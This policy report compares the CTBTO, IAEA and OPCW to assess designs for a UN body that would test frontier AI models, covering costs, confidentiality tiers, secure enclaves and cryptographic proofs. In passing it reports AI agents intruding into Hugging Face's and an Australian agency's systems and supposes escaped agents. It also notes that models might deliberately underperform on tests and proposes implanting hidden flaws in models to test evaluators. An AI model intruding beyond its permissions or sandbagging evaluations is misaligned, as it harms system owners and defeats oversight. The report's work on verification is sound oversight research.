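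The CTBTO's *On-site inspection* explains that the inspectors have to hurry because aftershocks fade and some of the most revealing radioactive elements decay quickly. They may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, about nine times the area within which analysts located the 2017 test. The inspected state has 48 hours to comment on a draft of their report and point out information it considers unrelated, and the final report then goes to every member. The Council then assesses whether the accused state broke the treaty, so members reach a judgement together at this last stage.

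No government can use this procedure yet. The treaty still needs ratification by nine specific states, including the United States, China and Russia, before it can take effect. The CTBTO nevertheless rehearsed an inspection in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the experts came from more than 60 countries, including Russia. Unlike the CTBTO, the EU's AI Office already has its legal powers, but it has too few people.

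An AI treaty could copy the fixed deadlines, which would spare investigators from negotiating access after each incident. It would do better to avoid the rule on entry into force, because if it also needed ratification by every country that builds frontier models, the United States or China could keep it from taking effect by not ratifying it. The treaty could start without them, but it would then not cover the countries whose models matter most.

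### What a sensor could learn about AI from outside

The CTBTO's design would appeal to an AI forum because the CTBTO can record an explosion in another country without anyone's permission. Without entering a developer's premises, the forum could estimate a data centre's size from satellite images and perhaps its electricity use from its power supply and cooling equipment. It could also track chip purchases. The forum would learn who has enough computing power to train a frontier model, but it would learn little about what a model can do, or even whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers.

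Moonshot, for example, trained versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without cyberattack material. From outside the building, the two training runs would probably have looked almost the same.

A government cannot set off a large nuclear explosion without producing a seismic signal, but an AI model can have a dangerous capability for months without doing anything an outsider could detect. Evaluators have to run tests to elicit the capability, and if the model is unreleased, they need access from the developer.

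The closest AI equivalent of a seismic event is an attack by an AI agent on somebody else's computers, such as the July intrusion that Hugging Face detected in its own systems. A forum could place decoy servers in many countries, record any break-ins and report them to all its members at the same time. It would often struggle to tell an escaped agent from a criminal using the same model, or to identify the developer. The full logs might also contain a working attack, so the forum could not share them as freely as the CTBTO shares seismic data, and most members would receive only a short notice.

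The forum could also run the same set of tests every week on models that are already on sale. But the developer controls the interface, much as Russia controls its stations, and could block the forum's account or change how the model responds to it. Stations elsewhere had already recorded the explosion when the Russian detectors stopped sending data, whereas the forum would have nowhere else to test a closed model if its developer cut off access.

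## Proposals for a UN testing body

The United Nations would need skilled testers and access from developers to gather its own evidence of what closed models can do. Sensors outside a data centre cannot provide that evidence. The UN's scientific panel can supply neither testers nor access, because it only reviews published research. In September 2026, leaders from about 20 countries asked UN members to consider a new institution for frontier AI. Others had already designed several such institutions, but few of the designs explain who would run the tests or how much they would cost.

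### The September call

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway started the appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The English text (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026) came out on 21 September with signatures from leaders and ministers of 20 countries and from the President of the European Commission. The Dutch government published it the next day, when Stanciuc counted 21 countries (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

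The leaders called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". They wanted governments and regional organisations to give countries in every region "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They also said UN members should build on what exists and "explore creating an international institution" that would be "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

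An institution that convenes states when a model crosses a threshold needs a way to find out that this has happened. The leaders did not say who would run the tests or where the thresholds would lie. They assigned trusted evaluation to governments and regional organisations, and gave the new institution the vaguer job of enabling verification. A group of national laboratories would fit that wording at least as well as a UN laboratory.

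The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to Stanciuc. For some of them, this may be weak evidence of their views. Prime Minister Burnham wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. In November, Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration. The declaration, published by the Government of the Netherlands, credits the September call with helping to prepare the ground. Three days later, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain and Norway promised to work together more closely on AI security and international governance. The American and Chinese absences matter much more, because most frontier developers are subject to one of those two governments.

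The idea also had support outside governments. A diplomat running for UN Secretary-General had urged states to regulate AI like nuclear weapons (Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026)). On 23 September the heads of major AI companies appealed to the UN for controls on their technology, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned of a possible "risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the leaders' words but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

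### Designs from 2023 to 2026

In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an IAEA for superintelligence, an authority that could inspect the most powerful systems and test whether they met safety standards (Klein and Patrick, 2024). Klein and Patrick expected a patchwork of overlapping institutions instead of a single agency.

The UN Secretary-General convened an advisory body on AI later that year. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, both of which the General Assembly created in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). It also recommended an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres that would share expertise and computing power, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The advisers discussed an international AI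 agency and decided against recommending one at that time, but they thought states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Supporters of the September call can reasonably argue that the Hugging Face breach and the hacking skills of the Mythos models meet that condition.

Scholars have described the powers of such a body in more detail. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would have each country regulate its own developers, for instance by approving large training projects in advance and controlling releases. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which developers above a computing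 power threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts earlier proposals into seven types by purpose, such as building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies or sharing benefits. Sorting them by who does the testing is more useful to a foreign ministry that needs evidence about a particular model. The UN could run a laboratory, accredit national ones, audit national regulators or pay outside evaluators.

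The estimates below draw on the budgets of three existing bodies and could easily be wrong by a third. AISI has £66 million a year, or about $85 million. The OPCW has €83 million, about $95 million, and some 500 staff, which is $190,000 per post including all other costs. The IAEA's regular budget for safeguards is roughly €160 million, or $185 million.

### An in-house laboratory

A UN laboratory would have its own evaluators and tests. It could download open-weight models, as anyone can. It would have to negotiate access to closed models with each developer, as AISI does, and the developer's government could object. Because the UN staff would come from many countries, including rivals of the developer's home country, developers would probably keep the weights on their own servers and let the staff work through an interface or on company premises.

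A budget the size of AISI's would pay for around 100 technical staff, but a UN laboratory would also have to rent computing power, while AISI has priority use of public computers. Renting 500 chips all year at $4 per chip per hour would cost $17.5 million. A guarded building, travel and translation might cost another $15 million or so, bringing the total, including the AISI-sized budget, to about $120 million a year.

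This funding would let the UN check disputed claims. If Washington accused a Chinese company of releasing a model that could attack power grids, UN staff could run their own tests before the Security Council met. The IAEA could expose the forged Niger documents in 2003 because it had staff who could examine them. The laboratory would be much less useful if it could test only open-weight models, since the most worrying findings usually concern closed ones.

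### A network of accredited laboratories

The OPCW sends samples to national laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests. An AI network could work similarly, with a small UN centre that sets the tests and accredits institutes such as AISI. The centre could take an open-weight model, train it to have a hidden skill or flaw, and see which institutes find it. This test would not need any developer's cooperation. Accreditation would also help governments interpret results, since members of the existing institute network have obtained quite different scores when testing the same model.

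Staff, computers and confidential information would stay in the national laboratories. This would make the network easier to build, but each laboratory would have access only to the models that developers and their governments allowed it to test. The OPCW can divide a blood sample among laboratories in different countries, but sharing a closed model in this way requires its owner's consent. The US government would also be unlikely to let a Chinese laboratory repeat a test of Mythos.

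A centre of 100 people would cost about $19 million a year at the OPCW's average cost per employee, plus a few million for computing. The September call also promised trusted evaluation to every region, so the centre might help to pay for laboratories in regions that have none. Five laboratories the size of Canada's institute, which has about C$10 million a year, would add $36 million and bring the total to almost $60 million. A laboratory of that size could manage little more than light testing on its own.

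The treaty network in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would be much stronger, because its institutes could pause development. States would have to decide how many institutes must agree to a pause. If one were enough, a government could use its institute to delay a foreign competitor. If all had to agree, the developer's home country would have a veto.

### An auditor of national regulators

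The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise aviation and leaves governments to inspect the airlines. Belfield's agency would similarly audit how governments supervise AI. Its auditors would not need access to the models. They would read a regulator's files in its own offices, interview its staff, and perhaps watch an evaluation to see whether the evaluators followed their own rules.

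The Paris Declaration is a small step towards this model. It promises compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. An auditor could tell other countries which of those authorities do the job properly.

A UN auditor would find much more to examine at the European AI Office than in the voluntary American review. It could give the United States a poor rating, but that would not show whether the next American model was dangerous.

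The IAEA's annual safeguards budget averages about $1 million for each of the roughly 190 states with safeguards agreements, though spending varies widely because many of those states have hardly any nuclear material. At that average, auditing the ten countries that matter most for frontier AI would cost $10 million a year, and auditing 30 would cost $30 million. The true figure could be higher, because interpreting a developer's safety case may require more expensive staff than accounting for uranium.

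### A buyer of outside tests

None of the seven types of institution in *International AI Institutions* buys tests, but the UN could hire evaluators to which developers already give access. The UN would choose the question, pay for the work and own the report. An evaluator paid by the UN might still worry, as METR did, about being invited back, because it would still need the company's permission for access. UN funding could make the evaluator less dependent on any one company, and the contract could require the report to list every question the developer refused to answer.

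Amodei has proposed placing permanent independent evaluators inside the major AI companies (Helsinki Times' *AI leaders call for slower development as OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO* (2026)). If companies accepted them, the UN could pay for some of the posts. Permanent evaluators would also avoid the delay of buying tests through a public tender, which can easily last longer than the few weeks before a release. Without them, the UN would need contracts in place before it knew which models it wanted to test.

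AISI examined more than 30 systems in two years. At 15 systems a year, its current budget allows at most $5.7 million per system, and perhaps half that if the other half goes to research and other work. Anthropic and OpenAI together now have about 12 launch dates a year. Testing one model from each launch date would cost between $34 million and $68 million, plus about $4 million for a team of 20 who could write the contracts and judge the results.

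| Model | Access to closed models | Who tests | Where secrets stay | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN laboratory | Agreements between the UN and developers | UN staff | UN building or developers' premises | $120 million |
| Accredited laboratories | Each laboratory's own agreements or national law | National institutes | National laboratories | $60 million, including five small new laboratories |
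| Auditor of regulators | Not needed | National regulators or their evaluators | Regulators' offices | $10–30 million |
| Buyer of tests | Evaluators' agreements with developers | Private evaluators | Evaluators' and developers' premises | $40–70 million |

The accredited network looks like the best place to start. Its exams can use open-weight models, so it could begin without a treaty or a developer's permission, and it would enable more countries to test any models they later obtain. A UN laboratory would be more independent, but without guaranteed access to closed models, it would spend twice as much as the network to repeat a lot of work that national institutes already do.

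### Money and recruitment

The UN is short of money. The General Assembly set the regular budget for 2026 at about $3.45 billion, roughly 7% less than in 2025, and the laboratory alone would take 3.5% of it. The United States is assessed 22% of that budget, so late American payments could leave a UN testing body short of funds, as happened to the OPCW. A separate organisation with its own budget, like the CTBTO, would protect the laboratory from cuts elsewhere in the UN, but not from the loss of a large member's payments.

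Developers could afford a levy, since the laboratory's $120 million is less than 0.04% of Alphabet's annual turnover. But states would have to pass laws to collect it, and voluntary gifts from the companies would attract the same suspicion as the scientific panel's donors have. The fairest arrangement might be a fixed charge that national governments collect and pass on, so that no company could threaten to withdraw its share after a bad test result.

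Recruitment may be harder to fix than funding. The UN sets professional salaries by comparison with the best-paid national civil service, which cannot match the pay at a leading AI company. The UN must also consider geographical balance in hiring, but most people with experience of testing frontier models live in a few countries. The EU's AI Office has struggled to recruit even though it faces fewer constraints.

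National institutes could lend staff for a year or two, as governments already lend experts to the IAEA. This would give the UN skilled people quickly and train evaluators from countries without an institute. But developers might suspect that borrowed staff still answered to their home governments. The UN would need fewer specialists under the accredited network or the buyer model, but still several who could spot a bad test.

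### Duplication and the choice of host

*Global AI Governance and the United Nations* warns against creating a broad UN agency for AI without a specific mandate, and suggests that the UN would do better to work on technical standards and ethics. This is a fair objection to a body that would research, regulate, train officials and test models, but it applies less to one with a single task that other institutions do not perform, such as examining those who evaluate models.

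A developer could also complain that American, British, European and UN teams would all ask for access to the same model within the same few weeks. The signatories of the September call partly anticipated this problem by asking states to build on existing mechanisms. A UN body could accept an accredited institute's report and repeat only a small part of the testing. Some repetition is useful because a government that distrusts Britain has little reason to rely on AISI's findings alone.

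Any building that holds unreleased models or working attacks will attract spies, and the host country will have the most opportunity to spy. The law normally protects UN premises from entry by the host's police, but the host still supplies the electricity and network connections and decides who gets a visa. In 2025 the United States refused visas to Palestinian officials who wanted to attend the General Assembly. A host can also do a lot to protect such a building, as the Dutch did when they caught Russian intelligence officers outside the OPCW.

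An American site would be the most convenient for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would not avoid American export controls. The June order on Mythos 5 applied to foreign nationals, who would make up most of an international staff wherever it worked. China would also object to sending unreleased models to the United States. The UN could instead keep its test questions and records in a neutral country and run the tests at the developers' sites, so it would hold fewer secrets worth stealing.

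### No duty on developers

Even with good funding and staff, any of the four bodies could have no closed models to test, because no international rule requires developers to provide them. The September call described testing as mandatory, but a statement by leaders does not bind companies. The Paris Declaration does not bind them either. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

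Some people doubt that a treaty would help. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy considered an IAEA for AI unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)). This is a strong objection to an agency meant to stop models from spreading, but a weaker one to an agency that tests them, because any laboratory can download a model that has spread.

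Supporters reply that states can create the missing duty. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Belfield's proposed limit on chip imports would press countries that buy their chips abroad to join, but it would put very little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips. The US government would have to choose to bind its own developers, and in September it was asking them to withhold models from a close ally.

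The chief executives who appealed to the UN in September could act sooner by signing standing agreements that set out which models an accredited evaluator may test, for how long and with which safeguards turned off. A signed agreement would let the UN begin hiring and building tests before the next launch. The American government could still forbid a company to carry out its agreement, but it would have to openly override a published commitment.

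## Does universal membership rule out sharing dangerous findings?

If developers gave a UN body access to their closed models, the body would soon hold findings that could help an attacker. A common objection is that an organisation open to every state could not keep such findings secret. Boatner (2000), a former CIA officer who spent two years supporting the US Mission to the UN, makes this argument in *Sharing and Using Intelligence in International Organizations*, advising governments to assume that whatever they gave an international organisation was "potentially available to all its members before long".

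The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A universal organisation includes rivals and states with weak security.
2. Its members can see what it holds.
3. The findings would help attackers.
4. Therefore the owners of the findings will not share them.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, that the owners would share their findings with a smaller or more secure organisation.

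### Rivals inside and outside small forums

The first premise is true, but it also applies to some small forums, such as the channel between the United States and China, whose only two members are rivals. Sharing is easier among close allies. Belfield points out that the United States already shares highly sensitive military intelligence with its NATO and AUKUS partners, and suggests that a joint AI project could use the same precautions. Staff would go through intrusive vetting of their finances and drug use, need approval for some foreign travel, and work in guarded rooms. This requires each government to trust the others' vetting, and 193 governments are very unlikely to reach that level of trust.

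An organisation cannot solve this by choosing staff by nationality. Boatner notes that some international officials have fled their own governments, while others have closer ties to a country they were not born in.

Small groups have not solved the problem either. There is no public record of all ten members of the institute network exchanging secret results, which suggests that the number of members is not the main obstacle. Shortly before the network's first meeting, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) observed that the network's founding statement defined no specific mechanisms for working together. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI website, lists handling sensitive data among the network's significant obstacles. In September 2026 the White House kept new models from AISI, which belongs to one of America's closest allies.

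### What members can see

The second premise is the weakest, because an organisation's founders can choose what members see. The CTBTO gives all its data to every member, while the IAEA withholds most inspection data from states outside its Board. The OPCW circulated the full Salisbury report to its members but holds back other material.

Many international organisations keep some secrets from their members. *Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020) argues that an organisation can receive sensitive information directly, have its own experts check it, and then tell everyone the conclusion without the details. The book's data suggest that almost half of international organisations have some process for handling confidential information. The International Monetary Fund has three levels of secrecy for sensitive banking documents. Carnegie and Carson found the protections at the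 International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Trade Organization "surprisingly robust".

Boatner's pessimism came mainly from UN peacekeeping in the 1990s, when the UN was reluctant to admit that it used intelligence and governments lent staff with little technical training to its situation centre for short tours. That is good evidence about an organisation without a proper confidentiality regime, but weaker evidence about one that has had rules and trained staff for decades. Members of a universal body cannot see everything it holds, but even established confidentiality rules don't always prevent leaks. The IAEA's confidential reports reach journalists, and two former OPCW inspectors breached its rules over Douma.

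### When owners want to share

Governments have shared secrets with universal bodies when they had something to gain. Carnegie and Carson describe how the United States disclosed intelligence to the UN's war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia after the tribunal developed procedures to protect it. The information helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević and other leaders. Germany had earlier released drone photographs publicly, which showed Serbian leaders which mass graves investigators could see and gave them a chance to destroy the evidence.

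Boatner gives another example, the UN commission that looked for banned weapons in Iraq after 1991. The United States supplied reconnaissance planes, and the commission relied heavily on intelligence from the United States, Britain and Israel. But these governments would not discuss their sources, and confidence in their information fell when inspectors failed to find suspected material.

Carnegie and Carson explain such cases by comparing what a government gains and loses from sharing information. It gains if the information proves its own innocence or a rival's wrongdoing. It loses if others respond in ways that harm it, for instance by hiding from its satellites. A confidentiality regime reduces this harm, so it helps when the government already has a reason to share.

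A developer whose own model does badly on a test usually has no such reason to share the result. It would not want to give the result to the UN even if the UN had fewer members and never leaked anything. The unstated assumption therefore fails in the case that matters most for AI. A legal duty to report would help more than better security, although a developer might still resist that duty if the organisation receiving the reports leaks.

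Australia's experience also suggests that information-sharing can fail before a secret reaches any forum. On 23 September 2026 its prime minister disclosed the June intrusion by an OpenAI agent into its health-statistics service, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia had learned of the intrusion only months later, according to a headline in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). It received no prompt warning even though it is an American ally and a member of the institute network.

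### The chance of a leak

The risk of a leak still rises with the number of recipients. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5% over a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is about 5% for ten recipients, as in the institute network. It is 16% for 35 recipients, the size of the IAEA's Board, and 62% for the UN's 193 members.

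This is a serious argument against sending everyone a working attack, but the calculation treats all recipients as equally risky. If one of the ten is hostile and has a 50% chance of leaking, the group's risk of a leak rises from 5% to 52%, about the same as for 147 ordinary recipients. A hostile government may also use the attack itself. Removing one such government would make the group safer than removing a hundred small states with no wish to attack anyone.

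The calculation also assumes that every member receives the document. If only 20 employees of the organisation see it, and each has the same 0.5% chance of leaking it, the risk of a leak is about 10% whether the organisation has ten members or 193. The risk could be higher, because spies would have a strong reason to target those employees and their computers, as Russian officers did at the OPCW.

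Counting governments rather than people can also make the risk of a leak look too small. Iran said in 2021 that the IAEA's document website had more than 1,000 users. If 1,000 people each had a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 99%. That is closer to the Agency's record than the 16% calculated for its 35 Board members.

Sharing a finding is less risky when it needs to stay secret only briefly. If the chance of a leak is spread evenly over the year, there is only about an 8% chance that one of 193 recipients will leak it in the first month. Boatner notes that much information in peacekeeping operations is valuable for only hours or days. Similarly, a method of attacking hospital software becomes less dangerous once hospitals have installed the fix, so a forum might safely circulate it then.

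### Dividing a finding into layers

Most findings contain several pieces of information, some much more dangerous than others. The third premise, that findings help attackers, treats each finding as a single secret. For example, evaluators might test an unreleased model and discover that it can break into software that thousands of hospitals use. The table divides their report into five layers.

| Layer | What the report would contain | Who could receive it |
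|---|---|---|
| A threshold was crossed | A model passed the agreed limit for attacks on hospitals | All members, and usually the public |
| How serious it is | A broad rating of the model's success rate and the skill its user needs | All members |
| Which model | The names of the model and its developer | Governments that can act at once; all members on release or after a fixed period |
| How evaluators tested it | Their questions, tools and instructions | The few accredited evaluators who will repeat the test |
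| The harmful output | The working attack | The software's maker and the people repairing it |

A hospital administrator in Kenya could act on the first two layers, for example by keeping backups offline and having staff on call to install a repair, but would have no use for the attack itself. Under this scheme, the UN could warn 193 governments while sharing the attack with perhaps a dozen people.

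Even the outer layers carry some risk. Thurnherr warns that leaked test results can show competitors and criminals which lines of research are worth pursuing, and that an estimate of how a model could cause harm might encourage someone to steal the model. The scheme therefore delays naming the model. The delay may not hide much, because so few companies build frontier models that members could often guess whose model had crossed the threshold. If a wrong guess damaged an innocent company, the forum might have to name the model sooner.

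The right audience for a result also changes over time, because results become less sensitive once a model is on sale, as Thurnherr's proposal recognises. The forum could set the date of each change in its rules, so that a developer could not keep a result secret indefinitely by repeatedly asking for delays.

The fourth layer needs further division when the recipients are rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) concludes that rivals could work together on shared protocols and on ways to verify claims about AI. Tests for biological or nuclear weapons skills are a worse choice because they can reveal security secrets. The paper cites a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough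 to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. An American evaluator could likewise explain to a Chinese one how to score a test without sharing the questions about pathogens.

The layers that are safest to share are also the least convincing. Boatner warns that governments distrust a conclusion presented without evidence, especially if it supports one side of a dispute. If AISI simply told the UN that a Chinese model was dangerous, China could reasonably ask for proof. Carnegie and Carson argue that the organisation's experts should examine the evidence and vouch for the conclusion. The organisation would need a reputation for impartiality and experts who can repeat part of the test. As at the IAEA, checking the evidence would not reveal what governments had chosen to leave out.

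### Fixed-format results

Technical tools can reduce how much anyone has to disclose. With the simplest, both sides agree before the test on the possible answers to a form, such as "passed", "failed" or "inconclusive". The Trilateral Initiative's equipment worked this way for plutonium.

Repeated yes-or-no questions can reveal a confidential score. If a forum may ask whether a model's score is above 50%, then whether it is above 75% or 25%, and so on, seven answers are enough to find the score to within one percentage point. A developer would therefore want a limit on the number of questions about each model. Someone also has to show that the answers are true.

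### Secure testing environments

A secure enclave lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. It is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the company operating the computer cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software running inside, which the developer and the evaluator each check to make sure the enclave will run only the programs they have approved. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

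Early trials were small. In 2024, OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, ran one with AISI and Anthropic. The evaluation took under two hours once the model and the data were in place, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). But the model was GPT-2, whose weights were already public, and the data was five rows from a biology dataset, so the trial tested the procedure without putting any company secrets at risk.

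By November 2026 the method had worked on a commercial model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The evaluation organisation AVERI used questions that no model had processed before, on subjects including cyberattacks and weapons. Singapore's institute used its own private questions about harmful content relevant to Singapore. The encryption slows computing by less than 5%, so speed is not the main obstacle. According to the paper, legal agreements and the parties' review of each other's code took more effort.

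The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. The questions they were hiding from Google were on Google's own cloud computers, and a Google service checked the enclave's signature. AVERI accepted the arrangement even though it could not inspect all of the model's code, some of which was proprietary. In general, a cloud company and a chip maker would have to work together to break an enclave's protection. A UN forum might insist on a cloud company with no stake in the result, but the developer would then have to send its encrypted weights to another company's computers. China might also object to trusting American chip makers.

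Model size is another limit, because the largest models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues leave encrypted clusters to future work. An evaluator testing whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack would also need a simulated network for it to attack, which is more complicated than a list of questions. The enclave also does not necessarily hide harmful output from the evaluator. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers to judge them, so they would have received any working attack the model wrote.

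A forum could use enclaves to give all its members a result they can check. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running tests in enclaves and publishing the signed results in a public registry. Kenya could then confirm that a published result came from the agreed test without seeing the questions or the model, though it would still need to trust whoever wrote the test.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation is correct without revealing the private information that went into it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains how this would work for AI. A developer first publishes a short fingerprint of its model's weights, which commits it to that model. The developer later sends each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or having to trust a chip maker.

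Producing the proof is much harder than checking it, which takes seconds at most. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that a proof for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or fragments of text, takes 803 seconds on a single chip. At that rate, a hacking test that used a million tokens would need four and a half days of proving, and frontier models are many times larger. *Beyond Training* (2026) rated the technique "Requires R&D" in September 2026 and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered it.

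Progress may be faster than that rating suggests. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's figure of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which would cut the million-token test to about five hours. The two systems differ in security level and hardware, so their speeds are not directly comparable.

The closest match to a forum's needs is *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves that a hidden model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. According to Xia and colleagues, its main computations take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token input. The method keeps the developer's weights secret but makes the inputs and the model's general design public. Publishing the inputs would be unacceptable for a test that uses classified knowledge about weapons. The score also measures how well the model does on a training objective, not whether it can hack into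 a hospital.

For the next year or two, enclaves look more useful than proofs to a forum that wants to test a closed model. Neither tool can show whether the test was good or whether the model recognised it and deliberately underperformed. Both also need the developer to take part.

### The dispute at the Security Council

Officials and company leaders argued about international control of AI at the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that he had told the Council a year earlier that the United States rejected such governance. The administration had also complained in its AI Action Plan of growing Chinese Communist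 Party influence over international bodies, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Better protection for secrets would address only part of the US objection, because the administration also opposes giving international bodies authority over AI.

The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised exclusive technology groups and called on countries to promote open-source models. The Associated Press reported that British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband wanted a single set of global standards. Standards contain few secrets, so Britain could pursue them in a universal forum while limiting who sees AISI's results.

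The companies' proposals differed in how much they would disclose. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for secure channels through which governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts could share new threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a system for notifying countries of AI incidents that matter to global security. Both ideas fit a layered approach. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim of July's breach, suggested requiring companies to share their agents' full records. These would help defenders understand an attack but could contain the attack itself, so a forum would have to remove some parts before sending them to every member.

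Some scholars who support a universal forum do not want it to gather secrets. Chesterman, in *Shared secrets*, argues that the UN should not collect secret intelligence itself but should be able to receive and use it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that companies and research institutions carry out standard risk assessments and share the relevant information through a warning network. The proposal is modeled on the World Health Organization's system for reporting epidemics and civil aviation's system for reporting incidents. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests tiers of membership for the network, with a core of countries that have established institutes.

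Tiers of access would help protect secrets, but they could leave out the countries that most need a warning. A speaker at a United Nations meeting cited an estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. Hospitals in those countries, too, use software that the best models can attack. A forum could limit the most sensitive information to countries with secure facilities and still have a duty to share the rest with every country.

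### The cases compared

The CTBTO, the fastest forum in the table, is open to every state, and so are some of the slowest.

| Case | Members | Access to evidence | Secrecy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | United Kingdom | Tests closed models if developers agree | Shares findings with chosen partners | Can test before release; lost access for about six weeks in 2026 |
| European AI Office | 27 states | Can demand access by law; no known evaluation under this power yet | Commission staff and appointed experts see company secrets | About eight weeks from an expert alert |
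| Institute network | Nine countries and the EU | Members' work and joint tests | No published rules for sharing secret results | Three joint tests between late 2024 and July 2025 |
| G7 and OECD reports | Seven states; about 40 states | Companies' descriptions of themselves | Companies leave secrets out | Yearly updates |
| UN Scientific Panel | 193 states | Published research | No published rules for company secrets | Yearly reports; 62 days for its brief on the Hugging Face breach |
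| METR's inquiry at OpenAI | None; a private evaluator | Records that OpenAI agreed to provide | OpenAI could remove non-public information | 36 days from OpenAI's disclosure |
| US–China incident channel | Two states | What each government reports | No public rules | No announced use |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open to any forum | Full weights | Testers control their own questions and results | Testing can start when the weights come out |
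| IAEA | About 180 states | Inspections under treaties, and intelligence from members | Board sees some evidence; most members see less | 51 days from requesting access in North Korea to finding a breach |
| OPCW | 193 states | Samples its own team took in Salisbury at Britain's invitation | All members could read the full report; the public got a summary | 39 days from the attack to the summary |
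| CTBTO | 188 states have signed its treaty | Its own network of sensors | All members get the same data | Minutes for raw data; hours for the first analyses |
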